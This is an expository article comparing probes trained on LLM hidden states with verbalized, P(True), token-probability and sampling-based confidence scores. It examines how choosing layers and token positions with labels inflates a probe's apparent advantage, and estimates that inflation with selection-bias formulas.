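# Selection bias when tuned probes are compared with untuned verbal and sampling confidence

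## What is being compared, and which choices in each method use labels?

Large language models produce wrong answers as fluently as right ones, so researchers try to give each answer a confidence score, which should be higher when the answer is more likely to be correct. A system can use this score to withhold a doubtful answer or pass the question to a person. One way to get a score is to ask the model how sure it is. Another is to sample several answers to the same question and measure how much they agree. A third is to train a small classifier, called a probe, on the model's internal activations, using past answers already labeled right or wrong.

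Papers that compare these methods often report that the probe performs better, but the comparison is uneven in a way that results tables tend not to show. Researchers use labels to fit the probe's weights, and usually use more to choose which part of the network the probe reads. Verbal and sampling methods mostly run at settings the experimenter chose at the start. Reporting the best of many probes also adds selection bias, because the best of many noisy scores is partly due to luck. One has to know which choices in each method use labels before working out where the probe's lead comes from.

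### Hidden states and the probe

*LLMs Know More Than They Show* (Orgad, Toker and colleagues, 2024) includes the question "What is the capital of Connecticut?" A model may answer "The capital of Connecticut is Hartford" and add something about the city. A script searches the response for the stored answer, "Hartford", and records the label z = 1 because it finds a match. It would record 0 if the model had answered "New Haven". Where string matching is too crude, a second model can grade the answers, as GPT-4o-mini does in *OpenHalDet* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of sixteen methods for detecting wrong answers.

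A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and processes them through a series of layers. Each layer produces a list of numbers for each token, called its hidden state. The models that Orgad and colleagues studied have 32 layers, and each hidden state has 4,096 numbers. Each layer computes the hidden state for a token such as "Hartford" from the previous layer's hidden states for that token and the ones before it, never from later tokens. A probe applied at the end of the question therefore predicts whether the model will answer correctly before it has generated any of the answer.

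The probe turns one hidden state into one probability. *Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models* (2026) gives the usual form:

p = σ(w·h + b), with σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

Here h is the hidden state, w is a list of weights of the same length, b is a single number, and σ maps the result to a value between 0 and 1. Suppose hidden states had only two entries and the hidden state for "Hartford" were (0.8, −0.5). With w = (2, 1) and b = −0.1, the sum is 1.6 − 0.5 − 0.1 = 1.0, and the probe outputs σ(1.0) = 0.73.

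Training means finding the w and b that give high values of p to answers with z = 1 and low values to answers with z = 0. Logistic regression does this by minimizing

−Σ [z log p + (1 − z) log(1 − p)] + λ‖w‖²

over the labelled answers. The sum penalizes confident mistakes. The term after it, the regularization, keeps the weights small, so that 4,096 of them do not simply memorize a few thousand examples. Its strength λ is a setting in its own right. Orgad and colleagues kept the default of a standard software library after other values made no significant difference.

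Using a probe also requires choosing a hidden state. The layer and token position of that state make up the probe's readout. The full results of Orgad and colleagues cover five positions: the end of the question, the last token of the exact answer ("Hartford"), the token after it, the next-to-last token of the whole response, and the last. With 32 layers, that gives 160 readouts, each with a separate probe that has its own weights and score. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) describes a sweep of this kind, with a new probe for every combination of layer and position on 3,000 trivia questions. Orgad and colleagues also tried taking the activations from three places inside a layer, which would make 480 options, though they saw no significant difference between the three.

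Labels can enter even before training. To find the exact answer inside a long response, Orgad and colleagues' script first searches for the gold answer, and has a language model extract the relevant words only if that search fails. A deployed system has no gold answer to search for. This use of labels is easy to overlook because the terms "training set" and "test set" don't suggest it. The search seems to be mainly for convenience, since in a trial on 1,000 trivia questions each of four models extracted the exact answer from its own output 95% to 99% of the time.

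Some probes predict something other than whether an answer is correct. In *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models*, Ghosh, Kumar and Garg (2026) train probes to predict whether ten sampled answers will disagree, which does not require an answer key. Their results on layers therefore do not carry over directly to probes for correctness.

### Asking the model: verbalized confidence and P(True)

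For verbalized confidence, Li and colleagues show the model the question and its own proposed answer and ask for a number between 0.0 and 1.0. They use that number unchanged as the score, and the procedure involves no training.

Researchers can ask a model for its confidence in many ways. *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (2026) uses ten worded grades from "No chance" to "Almost certain", which the analysis converts to values from 0.05 to 0.95. The choice of scale affects the results. In *Beyond 0–100*, Dai and Wang (2026) found that on the standard scale from 0 to 100, the three most common values made up 78% to 92% of a model's responses. For every model they tried, a scale from 0 to 20 did better on a measure of how well stated confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, adjusted for task difficulty.

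Ghosh and colleagues compared three formats for eliciting confidence on the same questions: an integer from 0 to 100, five worded grades, and a choice between answering and passing, with a penalty for wrong answers. The rank correlations between the formats were 0.13, −0.07 and 0.25, where 1 would mean the same ordering. The models were small and from one family (Qwen2.5, up to 7 billion parameters), so the exact figures may not hold for other models. Still, correlations this low make it hard to treat a model's verbalized confidence as a single quantity, and a paper that tests one wording has tested only one of many possible measures of it.

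Researchers can also choose whether to measure confidence before or after the model answers. Before, the model can only estimate whether it will solve the question, whereas afterwards it can judge the answer it gave. *CALIBER* (2026) treats these as estimates of two different quantities, which seems right, so a fair comparison should measure the probe and verbal scores at the same point in the text.

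P(True) takes confidence from token probabilities instead of a number the model writes. Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, show the model its proposed answer, ask whether it is (A) True or (B) False, and look at the probabilities of the two options as the next token. If the model gives "(A)" 0.72, "(B)" 0.18 and other tokens the rest, a common normalization divides the probability of "(A)" by the total for both options, so P(True) = 0.72 / 0.90 = 0.80.

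Kadavath and colleagues found that with no worked examples in the prompt, typical values were close to 50% and calibration was poor. They also tried prompts with twenty worked examples, and prompts that show the model five of its own samples before it judges one of them. More examples helped mainly with calibration and less with telling right answers from wrong ones. They drew the few-shot examples at random from the test evaluation. A worked example that comes with its correct verdict is a label, so the few-shot method used labels even though people usually call it training-free.

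### Token probabilities and repeated sampling

A token-probability score uses probabilities the model already computed while writing its answer. Suppose the six tokens of "The capital of Connecticut is Hartford" had probabilities 0.95, 0.99, 0.99, 0.99, 0.98 and 0.60. Their product, the probability of the whole sequence, is 0.54, their mean is 0.92 and their minimum is 0.60. The five easy words keep the mean high, but only "Hartford" carries much information about whether the answer is right. This method therefore also requires something like a choice of token position, and Orgad and colleagues compute its scores both over the whole response and over the exact answer alone.

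Sampling confidence is computed from several answers to the same question. The temperature controls how random those answers are. At 0 the model always picks the most probable token, and at higher temperatures it sometimes picks less probable ones. The simplest score, self-consistency, is the share of samples that agree with the main answer. If the main answer is Hartford, and five samples give Hartford four times and New Haven once, the score is 4/5 = 0.8.

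Semantic entropy summarizes the whole spread. It sorts the samples into clusters by meaning and, in the version that *HalluScan* (2026) sets out, takes each cluster's share p_k of the samples and computes

H = −Σ p_k log p_k

With shares of 0.8 and 0.2 and natural logarithms, the entropy H is 0.50. Five matching samples would give 0, and five different answers would give 1.61. High entropy means low confidence, so the entropy must be negated before it is compared with the other confidence scores.

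The shares, and therefore H, depend on the rule for deciding when two answers are the same. If the rule fails to match "Hartford" with "It's Hartford, on the Connecticut River", the shares become 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2, and H rises from 0.50 to 0.95 with no change in what the model wrote. *Semantic Entropy Probes* (2024) describes the common rule, which puts two answers in one cluster when a separate model judges that each logically entails the other. *Do LLM hallucination detectors suffer from low-resource effect?* (2026) instead requires a similarity above 0.75 between numerical representations of the two texts.

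The number of samples and the temperature also vary. Li and colleagues draw five samples at temperature 1.0, Ghosh and colleagues draw ten at 0.8, and *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts* (2026) draws three at 0.7. These choices can affect the results. In *HACK* (2025), lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.5 increased the number of wrong answers that semantic entropy classed as certain.

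### Two ways to grade a confidence score

AUROC measures ranking. It is the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer scores above a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. Random ranking gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. Suppose three correct answers score 0.9, 0.8 and 0.6, and two wrong ones score 0.7 and 0.6. The correct answer scores higher in four of the six pairs, lower in one and the same in one, so the AUROC is 4.5 / 6 = 0.75. Ties are common for verbalized confidence because models use so few distinct values.

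*Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) points out that a probe tested across different questions can get a good AUROC by recognizing hard questions rather than judging the answers. Comparing a right and a wrong answer to the same question rules that out.

Expected calibration error (ECE) measures how far confidence is from accuracy. It sorts answers into bins by confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and averages the gaps, weighting each by the bin's share of the answers. Suppose 60 answers have confidence 0.9 and 45 of them are right (accuracy 0.75), while 40 have confidence 0.6 and 22 are right (accuracy 0.55). The gaps are 0.15 and 0.05, so the ECE is 0.6 × 0.15 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.11. How to divide the answers into bins is also a choice. Dai and Wang use ten bins of equal width by default, while Kadavath and colleagues use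 ten bins with equal numbers of answers.

A score can have a perfect ECE and an AUROC no better than chance. *Calibration Is Not Enough* (Xia, Ulmer and colleagues, 2026) simulated a score that gave every answer the average accuracy of 0.5. Its ECE was 0.00 and its AUROC was 0.50, so it was perfectly calibrated but useless for picking out errors. Ghosh and colleagues found a milder version of this mismatch in real data. On 842 questions, verbalized confidence had about half the ECE of sampling agreement (0.037 against 0.070), but sampling agreement had twice the resolution, meaning that accuracy differed more between its high and low scores.

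### Which settings are open, and who sets them with labels

| Method | Open setting | Values in use | Set with labels? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe | Weights | Fitted to each dataset | Always |
| Probe | Layer | Any layer, or the last by default | Usually |
| Probe | Token position | End of question, exact answer, last token, average over the answer | Often |
| Probe | Regularization | Library default or a tuned strength | Sometimes |
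| Verbalized confidence | Wording | Free number, worded grades, answer or pass | Rarely |
| Verbalized confidence | Scale | 0–1, 0–20, 0–100, five or ten grades | Rarely |
| Verbalized confidence | Worked examples | Usually none | Only if the examples show verdicts |
| Verbalized confidence | Timing | Before or after the answer | Rarely; the application decides |
| P(True) | Worked examples; other samples shown | None or 20; none or 5 | Only if the examples show verdicts |
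| Token-probability score | Way of combining; span of text | Product, mean or minimum; whole response or exact answer | Rarely |
| Sampling confidence | Number of samples | 3, 5, 10 | Rarely; cost decides |
| Sampling confidence | Temperature | 0.5 to 1.0 | Rarely |
| Sampling confidence | Rule for "same answer" | Two-way entailment, text similarity | Rarely |

The last column describes common practice, but individual papers differ. For example, Xia and colleagues include a version of the token-probability score corrected with Platt scaling, which fits a scale and a shift on training labels.

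*OpenHalDet* shows the asymmetry within a single benchmark. None of its eight methods that work from text or token probabilities fits anything to labels, but seven of the eight that use internal states use correctness labels somewhere, according to the implementation notes. CCS learns without labels and needs them only to decide which end of its scale means "wrong". MIND depends on them more. Li and colleagues list it as unsupervised, but for the benchmark they train it on answers marked correct or wrong. Among the text and probability methods, they replaced the standard entailment model for semantic entropy because it would not run on their system, not because another model performed better.

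### Fitting, choosing and reporting

Several of the probes in *OpenHalDet* use the last available layer by default, so they use labels to set their weights but not to choose their layer. A probe can use labels in three separate ways, which the phrase "the probe uses labels" does not distinguish.

When its weights are fitted to labelled answers, the probe learns which direction in the hidden state goes with being right on this kind of question. It also learns how often the model is right overall, because in a logistic regression with an unpenalized intercept b, the average prediction on the training data equals the share of correct answers. A model asked to state its confidence as a number out of 100 isn't given this information. The advantage mostly affects ECE, because shifting every score up or down together doesn't change the ranking, and so doesn't change the AUROC.

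The probe's readout is selected from several candidates. *LUMOS* (2026) trains a probe at every layer, keeps the layer with the highest AUROC on a development (validation) set, and only then evaluates it on the test set for the reported result. This search can help because signal strength varies by layer and position. Orgad and colleagues found the strongest signal in middle to later layers and at the exact answer.

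Choosing which readout to report gives a method an advantage when the same labels determine both the choice and the reported score. If someone tries 160 readouts on 500 questions and reports the highest AUROC, that number partly reflects luck on those 500 questions. Cross-validation alone does not fix this. Out-of-fold scoring ensures that each answer is scored by a probe that wasn't trained on that question. But if someone computes 160 out-of-fold AUROCs and keeps the best, the choice still uses the labels from every question.

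A separate test set removes only the advantage a probe gains from being scored on the same data used to choose it. In an invented example, the best of 160 probes has an AUROC of 0.84 on the validation set and 0.81 on the test set. On the test set, a probe fixed in advance at the last layer and last token scores 0.78, and verbalized confidence scores 0.70. Reporting the best probe's test score instead of its validation score reduces its lead over verbalized confidence from 0.14 to 0.11. Of that 0.11, 0.03 comes from choosing the readout. The other 0.08 combines the benefit of fitted weights with any information in the hidden states that is missing from the stated confidence, and these figures cannot separate the two.

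The 0.11 gain is real, so the chosen probe should rank answers better by about that much on new questions of the same kind. But the baseline had no similar chance to improve, because in this example nobody tried 160 wordings of the confidence question on the validation set or fitted anything to the resulting numbers.

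## How did published comparisons choose their probes and their baselines?

Four studies published between 2024 and 2026 report that probes outperform the baseline scores. In all four, the researchers chose the probe's layer on labelled questions kept apart from the test set, so none makes the crudest mistake of reporting the best test score over all layers. But the comparisons are uneven in how many readouts the researchers tried, which data they used to choose the token position, and, most of all, how much work they put into the baselines.

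### The token can decide the winner

Orgad and colleagues tested four small models from 2023 and 2024 on ten datasets. Most datasets had 10,000 training questions and 10,000 test questions, but a set of arithmetic problems had only about 2,000 and 650. For each random seed, they split the training questions 80–20. They fitted the probes on the larger part and used the smaller part to pick the best layer at each token position, so the test questions did not influence the choice of layer.

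The token position mattered a great deal. These AUROCs are for one model, Mistral-7b-Instruct, on TriviaQA, a large set of trivia questions. A logit is a token's raw score before the model converts it to a probability.

| Score | Without the exact answer | At the exact answer |
|---|---|---|
| Mean logit | 0.60 | 0.68 |
| Minimum logit | 0.63 | 0.75 |
| P(True) | 0.66 | 0.74 |
| Probe | 0.71 (last token) | 0.85 |

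Earlier work often probed the last token. In Orgad and colleagues' experiments, a last-token probe scored lower than two exact-answer baselines that need no training, but the same kind of probe led by 0.10 when applied at the exact answer. They made the comparison fairer by using the exact-answer token for the baselines too. This raised the baselines' scores by 0.08 to 0.12, and without it the probe's lead would have been 0.19.

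The pattern holds well beyond this example. The appendix gives fourteen baseline scores for each of the 40 combinations of model and dataset: the mean, minimum and maximum of the logits and of the probabilities, plus P(True), each with and without the exact answer. The probe at the last token of the exact answer beats all fourteen in 37 combinations, ties with the best of them in one and loses to it in two. The probe at the last token of the response beats all fourteen in only 22, with two ties and 16 losses. Comparing each probe with the best of fourteen baselines, chosen by test score, favours the baselines. The 37 wins are therefore stronger evidence for the exact-answer probe, and the 16 losses are slightly weaker evidence against the last-token probe.

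One of the two losses is on TriviaQA with the base version of Mistral-7B, where the minimum probability over the exact answer scores an AUROC of 0.85 and the probe scores 0.84. The other is with the same model on a dataset that asks whether one sentence follows from another, where the mean logit over the exact answer scores 0.93 and the probe scores 0.84. On that dataset, the mean probability over the same tokens scores 0.02, which means that almost every wrong answer outranked almost every right one. Reversing the score would have given 0.98, and a few labelled examples would have been enough to notice the problem. Fitting a probe's weights corrects such a reversal automatically, but nothing corrects it in an untuned baseline.

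Orgad and colleagues chose to probe the last token of the exact answer. They report that it outperformed the first token of the exact answer and the token before that, and that the token after it did about as well. They name no held-out data for this comparison, so test results may have guided the choice. Any resulting bias is probably small. On TriviaQA with Mistral-7b-Instruct, moving one token further changes the AUROC by 0.01, whereas moving to the end of the response lowers it by 0.14. There was also reason to expect the exact-answer tokens to work well, since changing them would change whether the answer is correct.

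The language model that extracts the answer gets up to five tries, and the script checks that its words occur in the response. Orgad and colleagues dropped every question for which this failed, as well as every question the model declined to answer, so the AUROC leaves these questions out. They did this so that a failed extraction could not serve as a clue that the answer was wrong, which is sensible in a study of hidden states. But a deployed system would have to score those responses too.

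The P(True) baseline uses a single prompt, taken from Kadavath and colleagues, with no worked examples. No baseline asks the model to state its confidence as a number or measures agreement among samples, so the study gives no direct evidence about verbalized or sampling confidence. It is good evidence that a well-placed probe ranks answers better than token probabilities do when the training and test questions come from the same dataset, though its transfer tests went much less well.

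### Ranking many answers to one question

*Inside-Out* (Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models hold factual knowledge that they do not express. The researchers used about 1,700 questions on people's spouses, products' manufacturers, musicians' record labels and books' authors. For each question, each of three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters produced one answer at temperature 0 and 1,000 more at temperature 1. Another language model marked the answers. If the reference answer was missing from the samples, as it was for 64% of questions on average, the researchers added it by hand.

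For each question, a method's score is the share of pairs of one correct and one wrong answer in which it ranks the correct answer higher. Both answers in a pair come from the same question, so recognizing hard questions does not help. The measure is close to an AUROC within each question, but it counts a tie as zero instead of half.

In one of their examples, the question "Which company is Volvo B58 produced by?" is confusing because the B58 is both a Volvo bus and a BMW engine. Gemma-2-9B's candidates included two correct answers ("Volvo" and "Volvo Buses") and four wrong ones, which makes eight pairs of a correct and a wrong answer. The probe ordered all eight correctly and scored 1. P(True) ordered five correctly and gave "Volvo Buses" and "BMW Group" the same value of 0.98. The tie earned no credit, so P(True) scored 5/8 = 0.625. With half credit for the tie, it would have scored 0.69.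 Giving ties no credit penalizes coarse scores most, especially verbalized confidence, which is the coarsest.

Gekhman and colleagues had about 2,000 training questions for the probe and used labels to help choose which ones it learned from. They mostly kept questions that the model had answered correctly at temperature 0, and paired each correct answer with a wrong one sampled at a high temperature. This was meant to teach the probe to tell correct from wrong answers to the same question when the model probably knew the fact. They trained a probe at every layer and kept the one that did best on about 200 development questions, which came from the same pool as the test questions but did not overlap with them.

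The baselines, which used no labels, were the probability of the whole answer, the same probability adjusted for length, and P(True). Gekhman and colleagues also asked for verbal scores on scales of 0–1, 1–10 and 1–100, but dropped them because they performed poorly. That decision may well have been right, since P(True) did much better in their early experiments. But they mention it in a footnote without figures, so readers cannot tell how far behind verbalized confidence was, or how much of the shortfall came from ties.

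The probe scored higher for all three models on all four kinds of question, with an average relative gap of 40%. The gap was 14% for Llama-3-8B and 57% for Gemma. These are ratios, not differences in AUROC. If P(True) had an AUROC of 0.50, a 57% gap would mean the probe had an AUROC of about 0.79.

Much of the difference between the models comes from the baseline. P(True) was the strongest of the three baselines everywhere, and it is the reason Llama's gap is so small. The probe's lead over the other two baselines was considerably larger. If Gekhman and colleagues had compared the probe only with answer probabilities, Llama would have appeared to have far more hidden knowledge. The size of a probe's lead can therefore depend on how well a model responds to one particular question about its own answer.

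The gap in ranking also produced only a modest gain in accuracy. When the researchers used each score to pick one of the sampled answers, the probe's choice was correct 23.7% of the time, compared with 22.3% for the most probable answer and 22.0% for the most frequent one. For Gemma, which had the largest ranking gap, the probe beat the most probable answer by half a percentage point. The gains were small partly because all 1,000 sampled answers were wrong for 56% of questions, so no method of choosing could have helped on those.

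### A few layers, chosen by calibration error

*Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models* compares probes directly with verbalized confidence on five open models and nine datasets of factual, logical and mathematical questions. The probe reads the last token of the prompt that asks for a confidence estimate, just before the model begins to reply, so the two scores are well matched in timing. The paper makes this comparison once before the model answers the question and once afterwards.

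Each run starts with 1,800 labelled examples, of which 60% go to training and 40% to testing. A tenth of the training part serves as a validation set, which leaves 972 examples for fitting, 108 for choosing and 720 for the test. The candidates are every eighth layer, so three or four per model, and the layer with the lowest validation ECE wins. The gains over verbalized confidence on the test questions were:

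| Questions | AUROC gain, before answering | AUROC gain, after answering | ECE change, before | ECE change, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factual | +0.11 | +0.10 | −0.18 | −0.17 |
| Mathematical | +0.05 | +0.07 | −0.01 | −0.06 |
| Logical | +0.09 | +0.15 | −0.20 | −0.18 |

For some models, the choice of layer determined which method scored higher, much as the choice of token did for Orgad and colleagues. On factual questions, with confidence measured after the model answered, the probe for Llama-3.1-8B scored 0.79 at layer 16 but 0.66 at layer 32, compared with 0.67 for the model's verbalized confidence. The other four models were less sensitive to the choice of layer, and their probes outperformed their verbalized confidence even at the last layer tested.

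ECE on 108 examples is a noisy criterion for choosing a layer. With ten bins, each holds about eleven answers, and the accuracy of eleven answers has a standard error of roughly 0.15. The layer-by-layer test results allow a rough check. Taking the lowest test ECE that any layer reached for each model, averaging over the five models and subtracting the average ECE of verbalized confidence gives all six reported ECE changes to within 0.01. The reported changes are therefore about as large as the best choice of one layer per model could produce. With so few candidates, some of them nearly tied, a small validation set might be enough to pick such layers, but the ECE figures could slightly overstate how well calibrated the probe is.

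This concern applies less to the AUROC gains, because AUROC wasn't used to choose the layer. The gains may even be too low. For Qwen3-14B, probed after answering factual questions, layer 8 had the lowest test ECE (0.08) and an AUROC of 0.69, while layer 16 had an ECE of 0.09 and an AUROC of 0.79.

The ECE comparison has a bigger problem. To keep the measurements stable, the study samples its data so that neither right nor wrong answers make up more than 65% of the total. If a model solves 90% of a set of easy word problems and says it is 90% sure each time, it is perfectly calibrated. If sampling then reduces the share of right answers to 65%, the same statements have an ECE of 0.25. A probe learns the new rate from its labels, but the model is not given it. AUROC does not depend on the proportion of right answers, so this problem does not affect the AUROC figures.

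Verbalized confidence used one fixed prompt at each stage, which asked for a percentage and gave no worked examples, and the stated percentages were not rescaled. The prompt used before answering told the model to think briefly about the problem's difficulty but output only the percentage, and the open models had at most 32 tokens for the whole reply, which left little room for thinking. A better model can also do well with the same prompts. On factual questions, the confidence Claude Sonnet 4.6 stated after answering had an ECE of 0.08, lower than the probes' average of 0.10 on the open models. These figures come from different models, so they do not show that asking is better than probing, but they are a reason not to assume that poor calibration is a fixed property of verbalized confidence.

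### A wide search, and a baseline that gets labels

Xi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence*, ran the widest search of the four. They needed a good probe because they wanted to train a model to state the confidence that the probe had assigned to its answers, a procedure they call self-distillation. They studied two reasoning models, Qwen3-14B and the 8-billion-parameter Ministral-3, which write out a chain of thought before answering.

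They fitted probes on nearly 10,000 answers to TriviaQA training questions. They tried seven token positions, from the end of the chain of thought to the confidence number itself, and chose the last token before the answer because it was stable across models, datasets and temperatures and always close to the best. That reason suggests they used more than TriviaQA to decide. At that position, they tried every layer, two places within each layer and eleven regularization strengths, which makes 880 combinations for Qwen. They report 1,760 in total, probably because they repeated the search at a second sampling temperature.

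They ranked the candidate probes on TriviaQA validation data by ECE, by AUROC, and by how often the probe picked a correct answer from several samples, then chose the one with the best average rank. The selected probe used layer 24 of 40 for Qwen and layer 20 of 34 for Ministral, with different regularization strengths and different positions within the layer.

An earlier version of the study had also selected probes using validation data from two of the datasets meant to test them on unfamiliar questions. Xi and colleagues disclose this and repeat the selection without those data. Qwen's probe stayed the same. Ministral's moved by one layer, and its test ECE rose from 0.024 to 0.043 on EntityQuestions but barely changed on the other dataset. The extra validation data had made Ministral's probe look somewhat better than it should have on EntityQuestions, but verbalized confidence had an ECE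 of 0.627 there, so the comparison hardly changes.

They also looked at the 40 settings per model that the TriviaQA validation data could not clearly separate from the best. Even the worst of these had an ECE of 0.079 for Qwen on EntityQuestions, compared with 0.529 for verbalized confidence. This check is useful because it shows what would have happened if the selection had gone badly. None of the other three studies reports a similar check.

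For the comparison, each model answered 1,000 test questions from each of four datasets ten times, and stated a confidence from 1 to 100 after each answer. The probe did better in all 24 comparisons of ECE, AUROC and average squared error, and its ECE was 5 to 38 times lower. Some responses lacked a stated confidence, including 28% of Qwen's on one dataset, but the conclusions held when Xi and colleagues restricted the comparison to questions where most scores were present.

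The most informative part is what happened when other methods had access to labels too. These are the results for Qwen on TriviaQA:

| Score | What the labels did | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | Nothing | 0.178 | 0.825 |
| Stated confidence, rescaled | Mapped each number to an observed accuracy | 0.013 | 0.825 |
| Surface features | Fitted a logistic regression | 0.042 | 0.858 |
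| ConfTuner | Fine-tuned the model to state better numbers | 0.048 | 0.913 |
| Probe | Fitted the weights and chose the settings | 0.014 | 0.948 |

The rescaling is isotonic regression, which replaces each stated number with an accuracy estimated from labelled answers and never reverses the order of two scores. On this dataset, it removes the probe's calibration advantage by lowering the stated numbers' ECE to the probe's level, while their AUROC stays at 0.825. On the three other datasets, the probe was again better calibrated, with an average ECE of 0.062 against 0.274 for the rescaled numbers.

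The surface-feature method combines the stated confidence with the length of the response, the number of hesitations and the token probability. It uses no hidden states, yet it closes about a quarter of the AUROC gap between stated confidence and the probe. For Ministral it closes about two fifths of the gap, with scores of 0.669 for stated confidence, 0.770 for the surface-feature method and 0.915 for the probe. ConfTuner, an existing method that trains the model itself on whether its answers were right, closes about 70% of the gap for Qwen. It isn't quite a matched baseline, because it changes the weights of the whole model, a much larger intervention than fitting a probe. But it shows that a good part of the deficit arises because the stated confidence is untrained, and that training can remove that part.

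One weak baseline was the average probability of the answer's tokens, which reached only 0.636 on TriviaQA, far below what Orgad and colleagues got from the minimum probability of the exact answer with several models. The baseline's ECE implies that the average was around 0.98. A reasoning model has usually already named its final answer in its chain of thought, so writing the answer is mostly copying, and the token probabilities are weak evidence of whether it is right.

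Xi and colleagues also measured how well the probe ranks different answers to the same question. Here its AUROC fell to 0.650 for Qwen and 0.637 for Ministral, no better than counting how often each answer appeared among the samples. Most of the probe's high overall AUROC comes from distinguishing questions the model can answer from those it can't. Gekhman and colleagues' probe did well within questions, but the two results may not conflict, because they trained theirs on pairs of answers to the same question and compared its ranking with P(True), never with answer frequency. The two studies' results for picking an answer roughly agree. With 32 samples per question on TriviaQA, the probe's choice was right 77.8% of the time for Qwen and the most frequent answer 77.1%, while for Ministral the most frequent answer was slightly better.

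That within-question test is also the only one in the four studies that compares a probe's ranking with a sampling score. The table shows the four designs.

| Study | Labels for fitting | Readouts searched | Data behind the choice | What the baselines had |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Orgad and colleagues | 80% of up to 10,000 questions per dataset | Every layer at each of several token positions | Layer: the other 20%. Exact-answer token: no held-out data named | The exact-answer token; one P(True) prompt; no labels |
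| Gekhman and colleagues | About 2,000 questions | Every layer | About 200 development questions | Two answer probabilities and P(True); no labels; verbal scales tried and dropped |
| *Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models* | 972 examples per run | Three or four layers at one position | 108 validation examples, by lowest ECE | One verbal prompt per stage; no labels |
| Xi and colleagues | Nearly 10,000 TriviaQA answers | Seven positions, then every layer, with two places per layer and eleven regularization strengths | TriviaQA validation data; the position apparently on several datasets | One verbal prompt; further versions rescaled or trained on labels |

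## How much does picking the best layer and token inflate a probe's score?

The four studies above chose their layers on data kept separate from the test questions, so luck in that choice could not raise their reported scores. Some researchers with less data report the best layer's score on the same questions they used to find it. How much this inflates the score depends on how noisy each layer's score is, how many layers are compared, and how strongly their errors are correlated. A short formula roughly estimates the inflation, and several studies have measured it.

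### Why the best of many scores is too high

Suppose the probe at each of a model's 32 layers has a true AUROC of 0.80, meaning the value it would reach on an unlimited supply of new questions. On a sample of 200 questions, one layer might score 0.77 and another 0.83, because those questions happen to suit some probes better than others. Each layer's score is unbiased, since it would average 0.80 over many such samples, but the highest of the 32 scores is biased upward because picking it favours layers that were lucky. If the top layer scores 0.86, that score is inflated by 0.06, since the layer would still average 0.80 on new questions.

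Piironen and Vehtari (2015), in *Comparison of Bayesian predictive methods for model selection*, write each option's observed score as

g = u + e

where u is its true performance and e is the error in the estimate. Someone who picks the option with the highest g tends to get a high u, which is the aim, but also a high e. Selection optimism is the average e of the winner.

How much the best score is inflated depends on how close the candidates are and how many examples they are scored on. *A Selection Premium Decomposition for the Expected Maximum of Random Walks* (de la Pena, Lin and de la Peña, 2026) covers models scored on the same examples, whose errors may be correlated. The inflation is greatest when all the models are equally good, and it disappears when one leads by more than the noise can overturn. With normally distributed errors, it shrinks with the square root of the number of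 examples, so four times as many examples halve it. These results are for average scores such as accuracy. AUROC is computed from pairs of answers, but with a few hundred examples its errors behave in much the same way.

### A formula and a worked example

For K equally good options with independent errors, McLatchie and Vehtari (2023), in *Efficient estimation and correction of selection-induced bias with order statistics*, use the approximation

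expected excess = S(K) · σ, with S(K) = Φ⁻¹((K − 0.5) / K)

Here σ is the standard error of one option's score, meaning its typical distance from the true value, and Φ⁻¹(p) is the point below which a share p of a standard normal distribution lies. For 32 layers, (K − 0.5)/K is 0.984 and Φ⁻¹(0.984) is about 2.15, so the best layer should score about 2.15 standard errors too high. The 0.5 is deliberately cautious, and the result is about 4% above the exact value for 32 draws, which is about 2.07. McLatchie and Vehtari developed the formula for the log probability that a statistical model gives to new data, but it applies to any score with roughly normal errors.

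The standard error of an AUROC comes from a formula by Hanley and McNeil. For a true AUROC of A, measured on m correct and n wrong answers,

σ² = [A(1 − A) + (m − 1)(Q₁ − A²) + (n − 1)(Q₂ − A²)] / (mn)

with Q₁ = A/(2 − A) and Q₂ = 2A²/(1 + A). For A = 0.80 and 100 answers of each kind, Q₁ is 0.667, Q₂ is 0.711 and σ is 0.031. Multiplying by 2.15 gives an excess of 0.068, so the best of the 32 layers would score about 0.87 on average although its true AUROC is 0.80.

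The figure of 0.068 is too pessimistic for real layers, because the errors in their scores are not independent. Each layer makes a limited change to the hidden state it receives, so probes at neighbouring layers tend to get the same questions wrong. If the errors in any two layers' scores have a correlation of ρ, each error is the sum of a part that all layers share and a part specific to one layer. The shared part moves every score equally, so only the specific part, with a standard error of σ√(1 − ρ), affects which layer scores highest. With ρ = 0.9, the excess shrinks by a factor of √0.1 ≈ 0.32, from 0.068 to 0.021.

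The same calculation for 160 readouts (32 layers at five token positions) and for ten times as many examples gives:

| Readouts | Validation examples | Excess, independent errors | Excess, errors correlated at 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 200 | 0.068 | 0.021 |
| 32 | 2,000 | 0.021 | 0.007 |
| 160 | 200 | 0.086 | 0.027 |
| 160 | 2,000 | 0.027 | 0.009 |

Testing five times as many readouts raises the excess by only about a quarter. S(K) rises from 2.15 for 32 readouts to only 3.45 for the 1,760 combinations that Xi and colleagues tried. The amount of data matters more. Reducing the excess for 32 layers to 0.01 would take about 900 balanced examples if the errors correlate at 0.9, and about 9,100 if they are independent.

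The correlation of 0.9 is an assumption, and the answer depends heavily on it. McLatchie and Vehtari estimate σ from the spread of the options' observed scores, so they don't have to guess a correlation. Errors that all layers share do not widen that spread, so they do not affect the estimate. Real differences between layers do widen it, however, which makes the estimated excess too large.

### A score that is too high, or a layer that is worse

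Noise in the validation scores can also lead a researcher to pick the wrong layer, which is a separate problem from the inflated score. For example, layer 14 might have a true AUROC of 0.80 and layer 18 a true AUROC of 0.81, but score 0.83 and 0.80 on the validation questions. The researcher would then pick layer 14, whose validation score is 0.03 too high and whose true AUROC is 0.01 lower than layer 18's. A fresh test set would correct the inflated score, since layer 14 would get about 0.80 there, but the researcher would still be using the worse layer.

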